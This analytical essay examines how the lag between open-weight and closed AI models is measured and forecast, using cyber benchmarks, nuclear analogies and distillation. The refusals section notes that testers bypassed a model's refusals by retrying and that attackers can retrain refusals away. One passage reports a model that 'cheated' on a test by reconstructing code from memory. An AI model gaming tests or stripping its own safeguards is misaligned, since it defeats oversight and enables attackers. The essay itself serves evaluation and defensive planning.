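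Here the leader is the best closed model and the follower is the best open-weight model. Most of the errors also affect the measured gap between the United States and China, because most of the models in that comparison are the same.

### Contamination and training towards public tests

A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the test tasks or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident, since developers train on text from the web, where people discuss tests. A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. The model then really improves at those tasks, but its score overstates how good it is at other work. Both problems make the gap between leaders and followers look smaller if they are more common among followers, and larger if they are more common among leaders.

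The usual check is to compare public and private tests of the same skill. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and several American models on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. The table adds Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini from CAISI's earlier test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last two columns convert each model's lead over GLM-5.2 into points on CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

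| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Lead over GLM-5.2, public | Lead over GLM-5.2, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | −21 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 37 | 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 138 | 134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 58 | 278 |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on the public test and by 19 on PortBench, the private one. The difference between these gaps could be a sign of contamination, but it could also be due entirely to PortBench being harder. The same difference in ability produces a wider gap in percentage points when scores are near 50, and Opus 4.8's lead in odds is almost the same on both tests.

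The leads of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are much larger on the private test, even when measured in odds. Opus 4.8 may be the exception because it scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, but less than one point higher on the private one, PortBench. Anthropic may also have trained towards public tests, or Opus 4.8's PortBench score, which has a standard error of four points, may be low by chance.

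GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed American model, has almost the same two scores as GLM-5.2, which complicates the case against open-weight developers. Moving whole programs into another language may simply be harder for less capable models than fixing single faults. The conversion to odds is also rough, because PortBench measures the share of hidden checks a program passes, and passing one check may make others easier to pass.

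The better evidence comes from the study of 17 benchmarks, where the gap was about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. That difference is the best available measure of the bias, though other errors contribute to it.

Private tests can also leak, and some leaks favour the leader. Testing a closed model usually requires sending the tasks to its developer's computers. According to the 17-benchmark study, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and closed developers' systems had received ARC-AGI tasks. If either exposure raised closed models' scores, the private tests overstate the gap.

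### Faulty and compressed copies

Anyone can offer an open-weight model as an online service, and some hosts run it badly. Testing a follower's model through one of these hosts lowers its score and makes the gap look larger than it is.

Hosts often save memory by *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Mild compression usually does little harm. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes tests by 15 organisations in which 8-bit versions performed almost as well as the uncompressed ones. But the smaller model produced invalid numbers when testers used a 4-bit format in part of it. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. CAISI's check against Z.ai's published scores also served to rule out serious damage from compression.

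Hosts can also introduce errors unrelated to compression. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss-120b reasons, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high. Hosts were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the established Qwen3. This matters for lag estimates because testers want to score a new follower as soon as it comes out, when its hosts are least reliable.

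The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on Epoch AI's published scores. The researchers counted failed requests as wrong answers, but Epoch AI normally tries to remove such errors before it reports a result.

Moonshot AI found similar problems when it investigated complaints about low scores for its Kimi K2 Thinking model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many complaints came from users who had chosen the wrong settings, but that Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Moonshot has a commercial reason to blame its competitors, but Epoch AI's results support its finding. Moonshot now publishes tests for hosts. One is a mathematics contest with long answers, because short tests can miss the damage from compression.

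Faulty hosting may explain part of the difference in lag between public and private benchmarks. People who run private tests often avoid the developer's own service to keep their tasks secret, so they depend more on other hosts. A longer lag on private tests may therefore reflect hosting errors as well as contamination.

Outsiders can look for faults by comparing a host's answers with those from a copy they trust. *DiFR* (2025) tried this with 2,000 prompts and five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. One host advertised an 8-bit version, and its answers were about as close to the original's as such a version's should be. Three other hosts' answers differed more. The cause could be heavy compression or something harmless, such as different prompt formatting. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found such checks unreliable when a host compresses a model or substitutes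 another for only some requests.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model differed materially in how much text they accepted and how they handled errors. The safest solution is for evaluators to download the weights and run the model themselves, as CAISI did. Otherwise, they should publish the host and the date with the score.

### Prompts and tools

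A model's score also depends on the instructions and software it gets. On simple questions the effect is now usually small. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74 to 80 per cent, but with only 198 questions the differences could have been due to chance.

The effect is larger on long tasks, where a model needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and passes back the results. Switching scaffolds on SWE-Bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. A poor scaffold for one model in a comparison could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. The way a tester connects to a model also affects its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on a customer-service test through MiniMax's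 own interface than through the standard one.

Giving every model the same scaffold makes the comparison easier to interpret, but the scaffold may still suit one model better. For example, AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models, which probably makes the gap look slightly larger. CAISI used Z.ai's own mathematics prompt, which probably made the gap look smaller.

Comparisons based on users' votes have the same problem. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's site for comparing models, says that open-weight models at first ran without a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. Closed models usually had one. This may have disadvantaged open-weight models in the older votes.

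*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that when a company wants its model tested with its own tools, an outside tester should run the model with those tools and again with a standard set-up, then publish both scores. The difference between the scores would show how much of a measured gap depends on tuning.

### Refusals and safeguards

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and closed developers often add separate filters. If a tester counts a refusal as a failure, the model looks less capable than it is. Refusals by the leader therefore make the gap look smaller, and refusals by the follower make it look larger.

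CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their separate filters switched off. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but the public gets versions with the filters on, so an ordinary user may find a smaller gap in cyber skills than CAISI did.

CAISI did not remove the refusals trained into each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Attackers who have a model's weights can go further and retrain it to stop refusing. To estimate when attackers will have a capability, a tester should therefore remove the follower's refusals as well as the leader's filters. Readers can tell whether refusals lowered a score only if the tester reports them separately from wrong answers.

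### Unequal budgets

Agents can often solve more tasks if they have more time, so testers limit the number of tokens each agent can use. A limit makes the gap look smaller if it stops the leader first, and larger if it stops the follower first.

Even a limit that sounds equal needs a definition. CAISI counts each token a model writes in full, each new token it reads at 23 per cent, and all the tokens it reads, including repeats, at another 2 per cent. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 400,000 are new:

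200,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens

That is just within CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A model that writes longer chains of reasoning would reach the limit sooner, even on a task it could otherwise have solved.

AISI limits each attempt on its narrow cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and says this understates what frontier models can do. To check whether the limit had affected its estimate of the open-weight lag, AISI ran a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. So the low limit probably did not distort the lag estimate, though it might distort a comparison with newer models.

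Open-weight models would do better in a comparison at equal cost than in one at equal tokens, as AISI's results on simulated networks suggested. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Scores that developers report themselves

Developers can choose the most favourable settings for their own models. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compares developers' scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. Across 194 comparisons, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.51 to 6.55. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

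If the leader and the follower exaggerate their scores equally, much of the error cancels out. But comparing a follower's self-reported score with an independent score for the leader makes the gap look smaller. Early estimates for a new model often mix scores in this way. For example, scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 relied partly on Moonshot's own figures.

The size of the error in months depends on the score. On CAISI's scale, going from 50 to 55 per cent adds 35 points, and going from 90 to 95 adds 130. If the American frontier gains about 54 points a month, inflating a follower's score by five percentage points on every test would understate its lag by about three weeks if its true scores were 50 per cent, and by more than two months if they were 90 per cent.

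Published scores are not exaggerated on every benchmark. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own results and found no significant difference for any of them. Each comparison is weak because Epoch AI's standard errors are two to three points, but across all eight models the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average, with a margin of error of about two points. Published scores on this benchmark are therefore unlikely to be exaggerated by as much as five points on average.

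Developers can also mislead with accurate scores by publishing only those from tests that suit their models, and this may matter more than exaggeration. The six-month difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's results for V4 Pro probably comes mostly from the choice of tests, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond.

### The side with more models tested

Luck affects which model first reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60, and a model that would average 58 over many runs takes the test once. If the standard error is 2.5 points, the model has a 21 per cent chance of scoring 60 or more. If five equally good models each take the test once, the chance that at least one scores 60 or more is 70 per cent.

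The side with more models on a benchmark tends to be recorded as crossing thresholds too early. According to the 17-benchmark study, this is usually the closed side, so the bias makes the gap look larger. The study does not estimate the size of the bias. An analyst can reduce it by combining many benchmarks, as the ECI does, or by waiting for a second result before counting a threshold as crossed.

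Missing models can have a similar effect even when no score is lucky. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has no ECI score in the data for Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate. Its absence probably had little effect, because it came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and CAISI found it only about as capable as GPT-5.

### Which date counts

An AI model has at least three dates that could mark the start or end of a lag: the end of its training, its announcement, and its public release. An open-weight model may have a fourth, the date when people can download its weights. The right choice depends on the question, as it does when dating the start of a nuclear weapons programme.

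OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice can matter. Epoch AI's table gives its publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and its release date as 16 April 2025, 117 days later. With 147.27 points, o3 was ahead of every open-weight model until Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 with 148.22. The crossing lag at o3's level is therefore:

- 286 days, or 9.4 months, from o3's release
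- 403 days, or 13.2 months, from its announcement

Using the announcement date instead of the release date makes the lag 41 per cent longer. The announcement date may also be wrong, because the score belongs to the version released in April, and the version announced in December may have been different.

The choice of date for o3 would not affect every measure. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5, the first model to score above it. That gap stays the same whichever date is used for o3, because o3 scored lower than Kimi K2.5.

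The end of training is the best date for asking how far apart the developers' abilities are, but outsiders rarely know it. If they did, they could correct the lag between releases:

lag between the ends of training = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If two models are released four months apart, and the leader waited three months between the end of training and release while the follower waited one, the real gap is six months. Correcting only the leader's date would give seven. scaling01 suggests that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap, but this is a guess.

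The public release date is better for measuring when customers got a capability. It also matters for distillation, because a follower usually needs access to a model before it can train on the model's outputs.

### Models that the public cannot use

Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by 24 February 2026, according to its report on the model. It launched the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and only for selected organisations. Counting from February instead of April would lengthen scaling01's projected lag from 11 months to more than 12, though the version employees first used may have been weaker than the one released.

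According to Epoch AI, leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a developer never released a model that was better than any public one, outside testers could not score it, and the measured frontier would be lower than the real one.

Leaving out a withheld model does not necessarily change the estimate of how far behind the follower is today. Mythos Preview made no difference to scaling01's backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3, because American models had passed K3's level before Mythos Preview appeared. But leaving it out would make the score gap too small and could make a later crossing lag too short. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, withholds it, and releases an equally good one in June. If a follower matches them in September, the lag measured from public releases is three months instead of eight.

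Followers can withhold models too, which makes the gap look larger. More often, a Chinese developer opens a model to users before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Dating K3 from its announcement instead of its weight release would shorten a four-month open-weight lag by up to 9 per cent. The delay also limits early tests. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber evaluations on K3 because of how it was hosted.

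### Directions and a checklist

The table shows how each error changes the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. The sizes are not comparable, and adding them up would not give a corrected lag.

| Error | Gap looks | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Followers train more towards public tests | Smaller | Lag about 4 months longer on private tests, partly for other reasons |
| Private tasks leak to closed developers | Larger | Unknown |
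| Hosts run open-weight models badly | Larger | Varies by host; worse for new models |
| Scaffold suits closed models better | Larger | Changing scaffolds moved one open-weight model's score by up to 15 per cent |
| Leader's refusals count as failures | Smaller | Unknown |
| Follower's refusals count as failures | Larger | Unknown |
| Token limit stops the leader first | Smaller | No change in AISI's check |
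| Token limit stops the follower first | Larger | No change in AISI's check |
| Follower's own scores set against independent scores for the leader | Smaller | 5 percentage points on average |
| More closed models take the test | Larger | Unknown |
| Leader dated from announcement, follower from release | Larger | 117 days for o3 |
| Closed developers delay or withhold models | Smaller | At least 42 days for Mythos Preview |
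| Open-weight model dated from before its weights came out | Smaller | Up to 11 days for Kimi K3 |

A reader who meets a published lag can ask:

1. Does it measure a crossing lag, a backward-looking gap or a score gap converted into months?
2. Which event dates each model, and is it the same for both sides?
3. Who chose the tests, and does the lag change on private ones?
4. Who ran the follower's model, and was it the full version?
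5. Did both sides have suitable tools and enough tokens, and how did the tester count refusals?
6. Which important models are missing, and did one side have many more attempts?
7. How much does the lag change with another reasonable date, set of tests or rule for catching up?

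## Using a measured lag to predict the next follower

A lag that passes all these checks still describes only followers that have already caught up. Officials and defenders usually want to know about the next one. The simplest forecast adds the old lag to the date of the leader's latest success:

predicted arrival = date of the leader's success + past lag

Predicting the next follower from a measured lag amounts to guessing the forward-looking lag. The guess assumes that four conditions are about the same as last time: how hard followers try; their access to inputs such as uranium, computer chips and skilled people; how much knowledge leaks from the leader; and the size of the new step. Effort matters because a state that doesn't want a bomb won't build one, whatever the measured lag. Changes in these conditions can cancel out, so a forecast may come true even when several of its assumptions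 are false.

### The first Soviet bomb

In July 1945 American officials had no follower's lag to measure, so they reasoned from their own experience and what they knew of Soviet industry. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research for the US government, had told the Secretary of War in 1944 that a country with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty, largely because he believed it lacked enough uranium ore and industry.

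The declassified intelligence estimates fall between these two. In October 1946, the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 (ORE 3/1). By July 1948, the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest date and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the CIA's earliest date and almost four years before its most probable one. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the explosion on 3 September, but the CIA repeated both dates on 20 September in Intelligence Memorandum 225.

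A cruder method would have predicted the first Soviet test more accurately. The United States took three and a half years to get from Roosevelt's approval to its first test. Adding that to August 1945, when Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority, gives February 1949, six months before the actual test.

Some of that accuracy is luck. The Soviet project had a head start from its wartime research and a supply of American secrets, but it had to work in a country wrecked by war. In 1945 Soviet teams also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which an analyst who looked only at Soviet ore would have missed. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, believed this find had saved about a year, according to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

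### Forecasts of many nuclear states

John F. Kennedy said in an election debate in October 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. In March 1963, as president, he feared there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. The actual number was five at the end of 1964. At the end of 1979 it was eight, even counting India's single explosion, Israel's undeclared weapons and South Africa's first bomb.

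The assumption that capable countries would try to build a nuclear bomb was wrong. Many countries could have built one, but most of them, including Sweden and West Germany, decided against it. We cannot predict how many other states will commit to building a bomb from how long it took committed states to build theirs.

Intelligence analysts did better because they asked what each government wanted as well as what it could do. About three quarters of their judgements from 1957 to 1966 were right, but they still had trouble with dates. In Special National Intelligence Estimate 13-4-64, of 26 August 1964, they expected China's first test after the end of that year, but China tested on 16 October. They had seen that the test site was nearly ready, but they thought China lacked the fissile material because they did not realise that its enrichment plant at Lanzhou was already producing it. In October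 1965, Special National Intelligence Estimate 31-1-65 concluded that India would probably explode a device "within the next few years", but India did not do so until May 1974.

Past durations would have been a poor substitute for this work. By the end of 1964, five states had tested a bomb, taking an average of 5.6 years from the start dates that Hymans uses. For later programmes, that average predicts South Africa's first bomb to within a year, but its predictions are about four years too early for India, nine for Pakistan (if Pakistan had a weapon in 1987) and twenty for North Korea. It also predicts bombs for Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria, which all gave up.

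Some forecasts of nuclear proliferation may have proved wrong because people believed them and acted to prevent it, so they could still have been useful as warnings. Fear of a world with dozens of nuclear states helped persuade governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States later pressed South Korea to stop its programme.

### The jump of April 2026

AISI uses the four-to-seven-month lag it measured in cyber capabilities to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. During that time, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. AISI did not claim that the range would hold for the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

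Applying the four-to-seven-month range anyway gives a forecast that can now be checked. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, so an open-weight match was due between 7 August and 7 November. GPT-5.5 was released on 23 April, so a match for it was due between 23 August and 23 November.

Z.ai announced the most likely candidate, GLM-5.3, on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This score is the developer's own result on one kind of task, so it cannot settle the question.

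Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It competes with Z.ai and argues that powerful models need safeguards, so it has a reason to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, though it gains little by showing that a free model nearly equals its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. If every attempt were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The attempts are probably repeated runs on the benchmark's 41 tasks, which weakens the comparison further.

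Testers outside the two companies agree less closely. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so a four-month lag points to April, which agrees with Anthropic's result. In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of six to seven months earlier, between mid-March and mid-April, which only just reaches Mythos Preview. Counting the same lag back from GLM-5.3's release instead gives January or February, before the jump.

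The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that this followed a progression Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.3 is therefore comparable to some recent closed models, but not necessarily to those from April.

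Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Closed models also reconstructed code from memory, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

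Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This is good evidence of a large improvement, but it does not show how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview.

If the threshold is completing AISI's simulated network The Last Ones at least once, an open-weight developer had caught up earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it and GPT-5.5 the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. It came out 100 days after Mythos Preview, and its weights were due 11 days later, so the crossing lag was less than four months. But by then, the strongest closed models were completing the network in six or seven attempts out of ten, according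 to UK AISI and CAISI.

On this evidence, GLM-5.3 had probably reached Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits by the end of August, 143 days (4.7 months) after Mythos Preview appeared, but none of these tests compares the two on long network attacks. The result fell within the forecast range, but that range was three months wide and covered several possible thresholds, so one success is weak evidence of how well the method will do next time.

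### Planning with an uncertain lag

Defenders lose more if the lag is shorter than they planned for than if it is longer. Someone who needs five months to find and fix the flaws in a system will finish in time with a seven-month lag, but not with a four-month one. The lower end of the range is therefore a better planning figure than the middle.

The useful time can be shorter than the lag even if the forecast is right. Defenders can begin only when they get access to the new model. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But users aren't protected from a flaw until the software's owner has fixed it and they have installed the fix. The delay before users install a fix is more dangerous because GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into attacks.

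The frontier has since jumped again, on a harder simulated network that AISI built called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if the same lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. This step may be larger than the one GLM-5.3 matched, because models went from never succeeding to always succeeding between two releases about two months apart. The sudden change may also mean that Zero Energy has one particular obstacle, and that any model good enough to pass it succeeds every time.

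This kind of forecast has failed before because the size of the advance changed. Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to beat GPT-4. The same lag after o1-preview's release in September 2024 would have put an open-weight match in January 2026, but DeepSeek R1 arrived a year earlier. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance that led the ECI for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the median leader has held the top spot for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

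One could extrapolate the change in the lag instead of the lag itself. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that with each generation, open models take half as long to match the first closed model of that generation. But this trend is based on very few generations and cannot continue for long. If a training run takes three months, a follower that starts only after seeing the leader's model needs at least three months to catch up. The study of 17 benchmarks also found that the gap has grown since R1.

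Access to computing power may change as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tentatively argues that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has also stayed fairly steady. If export controls widen that difference, or American companies use better models to speed up their own research, followers may take longer to catch up than before. Smuggled or rented chips would have the opposite effect.

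### What would happen if the leader held back

An official who is deciding whether to build something first needs a different figure. The observed lag comes from a world in which the leader went ahead, and the follower could learn from it. If the leader abstains, the follower loses that help:

delay from abstaining = observed lag + time the follower saved because the leader went first

Suppose a follower finishes six months after the leader, and the leader's example saved it five months. Without the leader, the follower would finish five months later, so the technology would first appear 11 months later than it did with the leader. The 11-month delay is the relevant figure for someone worried about the technology existing at all, and the five-month delay is the relevant one for someone worried about this follower having it.

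With several rivals, the one that would finish first without the leader determines the delay. The time saved can be negative, because if a company abstains, its best researchers may leave for a rival, which then finishes sooner.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied its design for their first nuclear test. Holloway estimates that espionage saved them one to two years, and in 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated 18 months or more. The Soviet scientists also had their own lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in September 1951, 25 months after the copy. That gap fits the estimates, although work on the copy may have delayed their own design.

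If the United States had built its bomb and kept the design secret, the Soviet lag would on these figures have been five to six years instead of four. If it had not built a bomb at all, the Soviets would have lost much more than the stolen design. They would have had no American project to spy on when their programme began in 1943, and Stalin would not have had Hiroshima as a reason to give it top priority. They would also have lacked the Smyth Report, the official American history published in August 1945, which described the methods that had produced fissile material. The Soviet government printed 30,000 copies in translation. Nobody can say how many years all this saved the Soviets, but the total was probably more than two.

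Even knowing that a bomb could work was valuable. The German army gave up control of its uranium project in 1942 because it did not expect a weapon in time for the war. When interned German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, several at first refused to believe it.

### How much AI followers learn from leaders

AI developers can also learn from a rival's success. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, working from limited public information. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched after one person did it. He doubts that copied methods alone can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power, partly because leaders copy from followers too.

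Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because the follower trains on answers from a better model. Ho looked at smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On GPQA, a set of science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Training on R1's outputs can take as few as about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic accuses MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it.

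Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation could let a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power. Ho's guess is that this narrows a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. Converting such a saving into time requires another assumption, about how fast everyone's methods improve:

years saved = ln(saving in computing power) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the computing power needed)

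If the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a threefold saving equals one year of progress and a twofold saving about seven and a half months. Either would be longer than most measured lags between open-weight and closed models. The calculation assumes computing power is all that holds the follower back, so these figures are better treated as upper limits.

Distillation also cannot explain everything. Ho notes that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and that strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to this kind of training, on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A company would be unlikely to disclose that it had copied a competitor, but Anthropic had restricted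 Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which would have made it hard for Z.ai to collect many of its outputs.

### A rival that needs no leader

If the leader stops, a rival already doing the same work may reach the same capability almost as soon as the leader would have. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview and made a similar jump in cyber capability, too soon for OpenAI to have planned and trained it in response. Even counting from February, when Anthropic began to use Mythos Preview internally, the gap is only two months. If Anthropic alone had decided not to build Mythos Preview, a similar model would probably still have come out by the end of April.

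Chinese developers also do independent work. Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* notes that there was no suggestion that GLM-5 borrowed from it. This rules out a response to Opus 4.6, but not help from earlier American models. It is also uncertain how independent R1 was. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared, DeepSeek published the training method it later used for R1. It might have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, but o1 showed that the approach was worth a large investment.

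So the delay depends heavily on who abstains. If only Anthropic had abstained in April 2026, the delay might have been a few weeks. If every American developer had stopped short of that level of skill at writing exploits, GLM-5.3 might have been the first model to reach it. The delay would then have been the observed 4.7 months plus whatever time Z.ai had saved by following the others, which nobody has measured.
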